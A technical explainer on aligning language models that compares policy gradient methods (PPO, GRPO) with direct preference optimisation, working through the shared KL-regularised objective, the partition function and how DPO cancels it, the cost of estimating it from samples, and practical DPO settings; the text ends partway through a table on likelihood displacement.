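# Choosing between policy gradient and direct preference optimisation for aligning language models

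## What the two methods optimise

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns this from web pages, books and code, so it is best at continuing documents, which is a different task from answering a request helpfully. Alignment, in the narrow engineering sense, is a later stage of training that pushes the model towards responses people prefer. Most alignment training uses one of two families of methods. Policy gradient methods have the model write new responses during training, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model on a stored set of comparisons between responses. Both start from the same formula, and many of their practical differences come from how they handle the parts of it that nobody can compute exactly.

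### From tokens to responses

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In reinforcement learning (RL), the study of learning by trial and reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, so the model being trained is usually called the policy.

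Supervised fine-tuning normally comes before any preference training. People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This method trains the model token by token, but truthfulness and helpfulness are properties of the whole response. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, say that supervised training can teach such qualities, but only as far as the demonstrations happen to represent them. They also point out that the model always continues a human's text in training, but continues its own text in use, including its mistakes. Demonstrations also contain only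 responses to imitate, with no plausible bad answers marked as bad.

### Collecting comparisons

The training signal comes from comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Judges can do this for tasks they could not perform themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were no less useful.

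For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so any method trained on such data learns from inconsistent judgements. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes pairs judged by other language models and pairs based on votes on public comments, such as a highly upvoted Reddit comment and a poorly rated one.

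### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

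If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If the rewards differ by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of picking the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

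The assumption is convenient but not entirely true. A single score per response cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). The formula also implies that judges' error rate approaches zero as the gap in scores widens, whereas real judges sometimes make mistakes even when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

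A reward model is a network that estimates r. Engineers usually start from the supervised fine-tuned model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the stored pairs, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. If the network puts the chosen response 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts it 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes hardest on pairs in the wrong order. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a trap here. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when they shuffled all the pairs together the network overfitted in a single pass. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch element cured it. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers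 69.6% of the time. Given how often the labellers disagreed among themselves, there was probably not much room above that.

### The shared objective

Maximising the reward model's score alone goes wrong, because the network has seen only a limited range of responses and its scores outside that range are guesses. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model:

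$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself writes. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(policy probability / reference model probability) over those same responses. If the response with probability 0.09 had probability 0.03 under the reference model, the log ratio would be about 1.1, and with β at 0.1 the objective would subtract about 0.11 from that response's reward. The objective adds to the reward of a response that has become less likely, though the average log ratio over all responses is never negative. Raising β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how much reward it can gain.

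*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already uses this penalty, with β either constant or adjusted during training to hold the divergence at a target. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty besides the reliability of the reward model: it preserves variety in the responses and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

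When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the policy has less to exploit. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training that engineers often weaken or remove the KL penalty in such cases. *AgentMath* (2025), which describes a mathematics agent that uses tools, removes it to encourage exploration. The two families therefore have the same objective when they learn from preferences, but only a similar one elsewhere.

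### Two routes

Policy gradient methods maximise the average reward over all the responses the policy might generate. There are too many possible responses to enumerate, and sampling a token is not differentiable, so these methods estimate the gradient from samples. The policy generates some responses, called rollouts, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, the expected score for that prompt, from each score to get the rollout's advantage. The update raises the log-probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the process repeats. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the baseline, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the average score of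 several responses to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sampling by using the objective's known solution, in which every reward function corresponds to one best policy. This let them write the reward in terms of the policy and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry loss. A DPO training step therefore looks much like supervised fine-tuning. It loads a stored pair, computes the log-probability of both responses under the policy and the reference model, and raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model and no generation. However, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a rising expected reward. Policy gradient methods optimise the objective directly, though noisily, while DPO minimises a different quantity that has the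 same optimum only if the assumptions hold.

### The loss and the source of the responses

Choosing between DPO and PPO is separate from choosing between offline and online training, though people who ask about the first often mean the second. The first choice concerns the loss, the formula that turns judged responses into an update. The second concerns where the responses come from. Offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand, while online training generates and judges new responses as it goes.

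Lanchantin and colleagues show that the two choices are only loosely connected. They ran the DPO loss and varied only the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. They tried never refreshing it, which is ordinary offline DPO, refreshing it after every update, which is online DPO, and intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an earlier form of online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses at each step and another language model picks the better one.

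Policy gradient methods can also be trained on offline data. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts from REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, applied to a fixed set of prompts, responses and rewards. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites earlier work in which PPO on static data performed about as well as offline DPO, which hints that the source of the responses may matter more than the loss.

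| | Stored responses (offline) | New responses from the policy (online) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | Offline DPO, the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues | Online DPO: the policy writes, a judge forms pairs, DPO updates |
| Policy gradient loss | REINFORCE or PPO on a fixed set of scored responses | Online PPO or GRPO, the usual form |

The related terms on-policy and off-policy describe whether the responses come from the current version of the policy. Online training is often slightly off-policy because large systems generate text on some machines while others update the model, so the responses are a little out of date when they arrive (*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, 2025). The delay matters for policy gradient losses. In that paper, plain REINFORCE got substantially worse as the data aged, and PPO stopped improving.

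### A short history

Researchers were training agents from human rankings by 2011, on small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging clips one or two seconds long. They optimised the learned reward with policy gradient methods. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. The 2019 work on language models added the KL penalty.

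InstructGPT followed in 2022 and used PPO as the optimiser. Labellers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT's three-stage recipe of demonstrations, reward model and PPO became the template. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, mainly to save the memory used by PPO's second network. The reward still came from a reward model, which was trained on labels produced by checking answers. From 2025 the same algorithms spread to tasks where a program supplies the reward directly. The review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes GRPO applied to software repair, where the reward is based on comparing the model's patch with the real one. Lambert now calls RL the "load-bearing step" in training the most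 capable models.

### What a person choosing has to know

Feedback can be converted between pairs and scores, so either method can use either form. A reward model trained on pairs can score responses, and ranking scored responses produces pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, and for mathematics they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. Converting scores to pairs discards the size of the gap. Neither loss can use a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, because DPO has no pair to form and GRPO's advantages are all zero. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mixed training runs, this wasted about half the mathematics samples in each batch.

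The sampling budget is a harder constraint. *DeepSeekMath* used around 144,000 questions with 64 responses to each, so a single pass requires generating about 9.2 million responses. Offline DPO requires no further generation once the preference pairs exist. Liu and colleagues observe that online runs are often unstable as well as slow, so a team also has to decide how much instability it can tolerate and assign someone to monitor the runs.

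The last factor is how far the finished model's responses will shift from those in the data. If the stored pairs came from a different model, offline DPO starts with a mismatch between the data and the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to reduce it. Online training only partly avoids the problem, because its reward model also learned from stored comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues could collect new comparisons on their latest policy and retrain the reward model, but most of their comparison data came from the earlier supervised models.

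## The normalising constant

An exact formula exists for the policy that maximises the shared objective, but it contains a sum over every response the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum, and how a method avoids it determines what kind of feedback the method can learn from. People sometimes confuse this sum with a much smaller one, over the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which also turns positive numbers into probabilities. Programs compute the vocabulary sum exactly at every position, and engineers know how to reduce the memory it uses.

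### The sum over the vocabulary

The last layer of the network gives every token v in the vocabulary a score s_v, which can be any number. The program turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(s_u)}$$

The denominator is the softmax normaliser. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it has 128,000 terms, which a graphics processor (GPU) adds up quickly.

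The main difficulty is storing the scores. Training handles all positions of all sequences in a batch together, and a standard implementation keeps every score to compute the gradient. Eight sequences of 4,096 tokens have 32,768 positions. At 128,000 scores per position and four bytes per score, that comes to about 16.8 GB. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* that the scores take up 65% of training memory for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000, and 89% for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with twice the vocabulary. They also point out that generating text needs little memory for scores, because the program uses them for only one position at a time. A policy gradient run therefore has this problem when it updates on its rollouts, not when it generates them.

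The program doesn't have to store the scores, however. The log-probability of the token that occurs is its score minus the log of the normaliser, and a program can compute the normaliser in one pass while storing two numbers: the largest score so far, and the sum of the exponentials of each score minus that maximum. Suppose the scores are 2, 5 and 3. After the first score, the maximum is 2 and the sum is 1. The second score raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by exp(2 − 5) and adds 1, which gives 1.050. The third adds exp(3 − 5), which brings the sum to 1.185. The normaliser is exp(5) × 1.185 ≈ 175.9, the same as adding the three exponentials directly.

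Dong and Chang (2025), in *From Projection to Prediction*, built this into a single GPU routine that computes the scores and the loss together. With 32,768 positions and a vocabulary of 131,072, memory fell from 36.6 GB to 1.3 GB and the time from 50 to 27 milliseconds. The standard method used more than twice the memory needed to store one copy of the scores. One copy of the output layer's weights would take up most of the remaining 1.3 GB. Wijmans and colleagues had used the same idea a year earlier. Their routine recomputes the scores block by block to compute the gradient, and skips entries too small to register at the precision of the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 2B, it cut the memory for the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training.

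A simpler remedy is to process a few positions at a time and discard their scores before moving on. Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, describes chunks of 256 positions, which would need about 131 MB for a vocabulary of 128,000. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this change alone raised the longest sequence that fitted on one 80 GB card from 32,000 to 160,000 tokens. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* gives a typical peak-memory saving of about 30%, and up to 50% for models with large vocabularies, usually without taking longer. Wijmans and colleagues are less optimistic about chunking in general, because smaller chunks save more memory but take longer.

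Preference losses are harder to chunk than supervised ones. The supervised loss is a sum over tokens, so the program can finish one chunk's gradient before starting the next. In DPO, the size of every token's gradient depends on the total log-probabilities of both responses, so the program can't finish any chunk's gradient until it has those totals. TRL makes chunking the default only in its supervised trainer. For DPO and GRPO it offers Liger Kernel, an open-source set of GPU routines. *Liger-Kernel*, by Hsu, Dai and colleagues, reports about 60% less GPU memory and 20% higher throughput than Hugging Face's baselines on widely used models. The project page advertises memory savings of up to 80% for DPO and similar losses.

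### The best policy in closed form

The sum over responses appears when we solve for the best policy. For a single prompt x, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the probabilities must add up to 1. The usual tool for such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that charges for total probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) follows this route. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response and setting the result to zero gives

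$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(y | x) gives π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor has to be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

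Z(x) is the normalising constant, or partition function. It is called a constant because it doesn't depend on the response, though it varies with the prompt. The objective is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards in every direction, so this solution is the only maximum.

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the exponential weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(4) ≈ 54.60. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 1.85 and 2.73, which sum to Z ≈ 5.28. Dividing each product by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, which are about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. The table shows how these probabilities change with β.

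| β | Z | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 5.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 24 million | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1.70 |

The effect of β depends on its size relative to the spread of the rewards, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward model. Doubling both β and the rewards leaves π* unchanged.

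*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This makes it easier to see why the KL penalty preserves fluency and variety, because the target is a reweighted version of the reference model, and a response that the reference model almost never writes needs a large reward to become common. At β = 0.5, one more point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by exp(2), or about 7.4. A response that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model therefore needs a reward about 6.9 points higher to become equally likely.

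The formula also implies that, under the best policy, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response and equals β log Z(x). In the example with β = 0.5, response C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 × log(0.517/0.05) ≈ 1.17, which leaves 0.83. Response A has a reward of 0, but its penalty is −0.83 because it has become less likely, which also leaves 0.83.

The sum is easy to compute for three responses, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10^511 strings of exactly 100 tokens, and a response may be much longer. The policy also assigns a probability to each of these strings, but those probabilities sum to 1 automatically because the softmax normalises the next-token probabilities at every step. The reward, however, applies to the finished response. To normalise π* one token at a time, a program would need to compute, for every partial response, the average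 of exp(r/β) over all the ways of completing it, which is as hard as computing Z(x).

No training run quite reaches the ideal that the formula describes. A real network cannot represent every distribution over text, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms optimise approximations to the objective.

### How the constant cancels in DPO

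Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which takes only two log-probabilities to compute. The second is still out of reach, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when both responses answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

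$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the reward model's loss, and replacing the unknown π* with the policy π_θ that we are training, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

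The DPO loss is an average over the stored pairs. It is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratios replacing the reward network's output.

In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C under π* are −0.83, 0.17 and 1.17. These are the true rewards minus 0.83, so the differences between them are the same as between the true rewards. If judges choose between B and C as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they pick C 73% of the time. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. The average loss on this pair is lowest, at about 0.582, when the gap between the implicit rewards is exactly 1. It can't reach zero because the judges sometimes pick B.

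Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy's log-ratios can represent any reward function, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Two reward functions that differ only by such an amount predict the same choices and have the same best policy, so there is no need to distinguish them. Every group of reward functions that differ only in this way contains one for which Z(x) = 1, and DPO's implicit reward is always that one. In the example, subtracting 0.83 from each of the three rewards gives Z = 1. The same argument works for rankings of more than two responses, which Rafailov and colleagues handle with the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry.

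Because the normalising constant cancels, the loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between compared responses. Suppose the dataset compares B with C but never includes A. The policy π* = (0.13, 0.35, 0.52) minimises the loss, but so does a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.913, 0.035 and 0.052. Both policies have the same ratio of C to B, so their loss is identical, although the second nearly always writes A, the worst response. A real dataset leaves nearly all of the 10^511 possible responses uncompared. The loss does not directly constrain their probabilities, which makes likelihood displacement possible during DPO training.

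The two responses must also share their prompt, including any earlier conversation. Otherwise β log Z(x) takes a different value for each and doesn't fully cancel. With a single scored response, the whole term stays in the equation, so plain DPO needs pairs, and methods that train on individual scores must estimate, learn or fix Z(x).

### Why policy gradients do not need it

Policy gradient methods keep the reward explicit, and they avoid Z(x) for a different reason. If we substitute the expression for the reward into the objective, the reference model's log-probabilities cancel and we get

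$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full proof. The first term depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and β, but not on the policy, so its gradient is zero. Maximising J therefore means bringing the policy as close as possible to π*, and an algorithm can do this without knowing the maximum value of J.

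With β = 0.5 in the example, the maximum is 0.83. The reference model has an average reward of 0.35 and no KL penalty, so it falls 0.48 short. A policy that always writes C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 × log(1/0.05) ≈ 1.50, so its total is 0.50, which is 0.33 short. In both cases the shortfall equals β times the policy's divergence from π*.

The algorithm scores each rollout and subtracts a KL penalty estimated from the same samples, so it doesn't need to sum over all possible responses. The constant does have some effect on how noisy the gradient is. Rafailov and colleagues argue that β log Z(x) acts as a baseline, and that without it the gradient could have high variance and make training unstable. They say PPO's learned value function can serve as a substitute but can also be hard to train, and they consider it an advantage of DPO that it needs no baseline.

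They are right that policy gradients need a baseline, but it doesn't have to be β log Z(x). Subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. A natural choice is the current policy's average penalised reward (reward minus KL penalty), which an algorithm can estimate from a few rollouts. In the example, this average starts at 0.35 and rises to 0.83 as the policy approaches π*. It equals β log Z(x) only when the policy reaches π*, where every rollout has the same penalised reward. Every advantage is then zero and, in this ideal case, so is the noise.

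### Estimating Z(x) from samples

The size of the sum is not, by itself, enough to make Z(x) impossible to estimate. Pollsters estimate averages over millions of people from a thousand interviews, and Z(x) is an average too:

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

One could estimate the normalising constant by having the reference model write n responses, scoring them, and averaging exp(r/β). Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that the constant depends only on the distribution of the rewards, however many distinct responses there are. The estimate is right on average for any n, but its variance is high because the exponential gives a few high-reward responses nearly all the weight.

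Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then exp(r/β) has mean exp(1/(2β²)), and its variance divided by the square of its mean is

$$\exp(1/\beta^2) - 1$$

Averaging n samples divides the expression above by n, and the square root of the result is the relative error. For a relative error of 10%, n must be 100 times that expression.

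| β | Relative variance per sample | Samples for 10% error in Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 5,400 |
| 0.3 | 67,000 | 6.7 million |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 |

Matrenok and colleagues say that β is typically around 0.1 or lower in practice, and they estimate that β = 0.1 requires about 10^40 samples per prompt. Their estimate comes from the same formula with a looser criterion. They consider the error in β log Z, which for large n is about β times the relative error in Z, and take n = exp(100) as enough for "a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio". With that many samples, the relative error in Z is about 100%, and the error in β log Z is about 0.1, or a tenth of the standard deviation of the rewards. That is a sensible standard, since a training loss would use β log Z. But exp(100) is 2.7 × 10^43, so their rounded figure of 10^40 is too low by a factor of about 2,700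 even by their own criterion. Reducing the relative error in Z to 10% would take 100 times as many samples again. The approximation behind their formula also assumes n is much larger than exp(100), so it is only a rough guide at n = exp(100).

But variance may be too strict a test. Estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another is called importance sampling. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) ties the required sample size to the χ² divergence between the two distributions plus one, which for these normal rewards is exactly exp(1/β²). That measure averages the squares of the weights, so a huge weight that appears once in a trillion trillion samples can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL[π* || π_ref]) samples are necessary and sufficient. The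 KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so extreme weights affect it less. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the requirement based on KL never exceeds the one based on χ², and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

For standard normal rewards, the KL divergence is 1/(2β²), or 50 at β = 0.1. The better theory therefore lowers the requirement by more than twenty orders of magnitude, to exp(50), or about 5 × 10^21 samples for each prompt. The method is still impractical, since *DeepSeekMath* generated only about 9 million responses in a whole pass over its training questions.

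Under π* the rewards are again normal with standard deviation 1, but their mean rises to 1/β. At β = 0.1, the responses that make up most of Z(x) have rewards around 10 standard deviations above the reference model's average, and fewer than one response in 10^23 reaches that level. A sample of 1,000 responses would typically have a maximum reward of about 3.2. The estimate of β log Z would be near 2.6, but the true value is 5. A second estimate from another 1,000 responses would usually be within a few tenths of the first, so the spread between repeated estimates would not reveal the error.

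Real rewards don't follow a normal curve ten standard deviations out, and a reward model may not score any response that high. Matrenok and colleagues expect the same problem for any distribution with a right tail, though its severity depends on the tail's shape. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, again with β = 0.1, the relative variance per sample is only about 4, and 400 samples give 10% error. Part of this improvement comes from the smaller spread, since the standard deviation is now 0.29. Normal rewards with that standard deviation would still need about 416,000 samples, so the ceiling on the reward reduces the number needed by a factor of roughly a thousand.

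### Pass/fail rewards

The easiest case is a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers the prompt correctly with probability p, then

$$Z(x) = (1-p) + p\,\exp(1/\beta)$$

Every string either passes or fails, so the only unknown in Z is the pass rate p. We can estimate p by counting, which Matrenok and colleagues also recommend when the reward takes fewer than about ten values. The relative variance of the Z estimate per sample never exceeds (1 − p)/p, however small β is. For 10% error in Z, 100 samples are enough at a pass rate of 0.5, and 900 at 0.1. At β = 0.1, that error shifts β log Z by only about 0.01.

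Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the connection in the opposite direction, estimating each prompt's pass rate from β log Z. They train a network alongside the policy to predict the constant, and the reference is the policy from just before each update. They show that the pass rate equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. They drop the KL term, which stayed below 0.004 on average throughout a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Z here is the value that best fits the current policy, and it can be far from the exact constant in the formula above. With a pass rate of 0.3 and β = 0.1, the exact β log Z is 0.88, but the fitted value is close to 0.3 because the policy has taken only a small step towards π*.

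Counting correct samples still gives poor estimates on hard prompts. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples will contain no correct answer about 94% of the time. The estimate of β log Z is then 0, but at β = 0.1 the true value is 0.31. The best policy for that prompt would solve it 96% of the time, which can't be inferred from 64 failures.

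## Running direct preference optimisation

A DPO run needs a starting model, a frozen copy of it, a file of preference pairs and an ordinary supervised trainer. The loss takes about ten lines of code. Choosing the pairs, the value of β and the checkpoint to keep is harder. The training loss is a poor guide to all three choices because it depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair.

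### Preparing the model and the pairs

The reference model is normally the supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses in the pairs. If another model wrote them, the supervised model first goes through an extra round of fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the resulting model serves as both the reference model and the starting policy. Without this step, DPO adjusts the probabilities of text the model would almost never produce, and the text it does produce changes only as a side effect.

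The reference model can also be stronger than the policy. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model only on the 40% of tokens where the reference model most favoured a change. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, this method scored 14.5% with a reference model of the same size and 22.5% with a 10-billion-parameter one, compared with 13.4% for ordinary DPO. The larger model acts as a teacher, so the result is weak evidence about plain DPO. Dong also does not identify the models.

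The next step is to filter the preference data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems with such data: annotators with different values, pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, and wrong labels. Deleting pairs helps with near-ties and wrong labels, but it can make the problem of differing values worse, because the pairs annotators disagree on may be the only record of a minority's preferences.

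The reference model and the pairs never change, so a program can compute the reference log-probabilities once, save two numbers per pair and unload the reference model. For 60,000 pairs, these numbers take up less than half a megabyte. Each number should sum the log-probabilities of the response tokens only, and the prompt format and truncation must match those used in training. The numbers need 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values around −400 are 2 apart, which is a large gap when the signal may be a difference of only 10. As a check, the loss at the first step should be 0.693 for every pair.

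### The gradient and the choice of β

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward, β times the response's log-ratio. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force. The σ factor is a weight that depends on how well the policy already separates the pair. It starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 if the policy moves the pair in the wrong direction. As the chosen response pulls ahead, the weight shrinks to 0.27 at a gap of 1 in implicit reward, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

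Without the weight, nothing limits how far training pushes down rejected responses, because a log-probability has no lower bound. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tried only raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

β sets how far the policy must move before the weight fades. For the weight to fall to 0.05, the chosen response's log-ratio must exceed the rejected one's by about 6 at β = 0.5, 29 at β = 0.1 and 294 at β = 0.01. A low β therefore lets each pair keep pulling the policy away from the reference model for much longer. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels that effect.

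Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and the RMSprop optimiser, and raised the learning rate from zero to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they raised β to 0.5. Dong tried five values of β between 0.001 and 0.1 with the token-selection method and got the best Arena-Hard score at 0.01 and the worst at 0.1. A published default is therefore only a starting point, and a sweep over β is practical because every run reuses the same pairs and stored log-probabilities.

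### Likelihood displacement

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50. The table shows two training results with the same loss.

| | Start | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | −40 | −42 | −35 |
| Rejected log-probability | −50 | −62 | −55 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
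| Gap | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Weight on the next update | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

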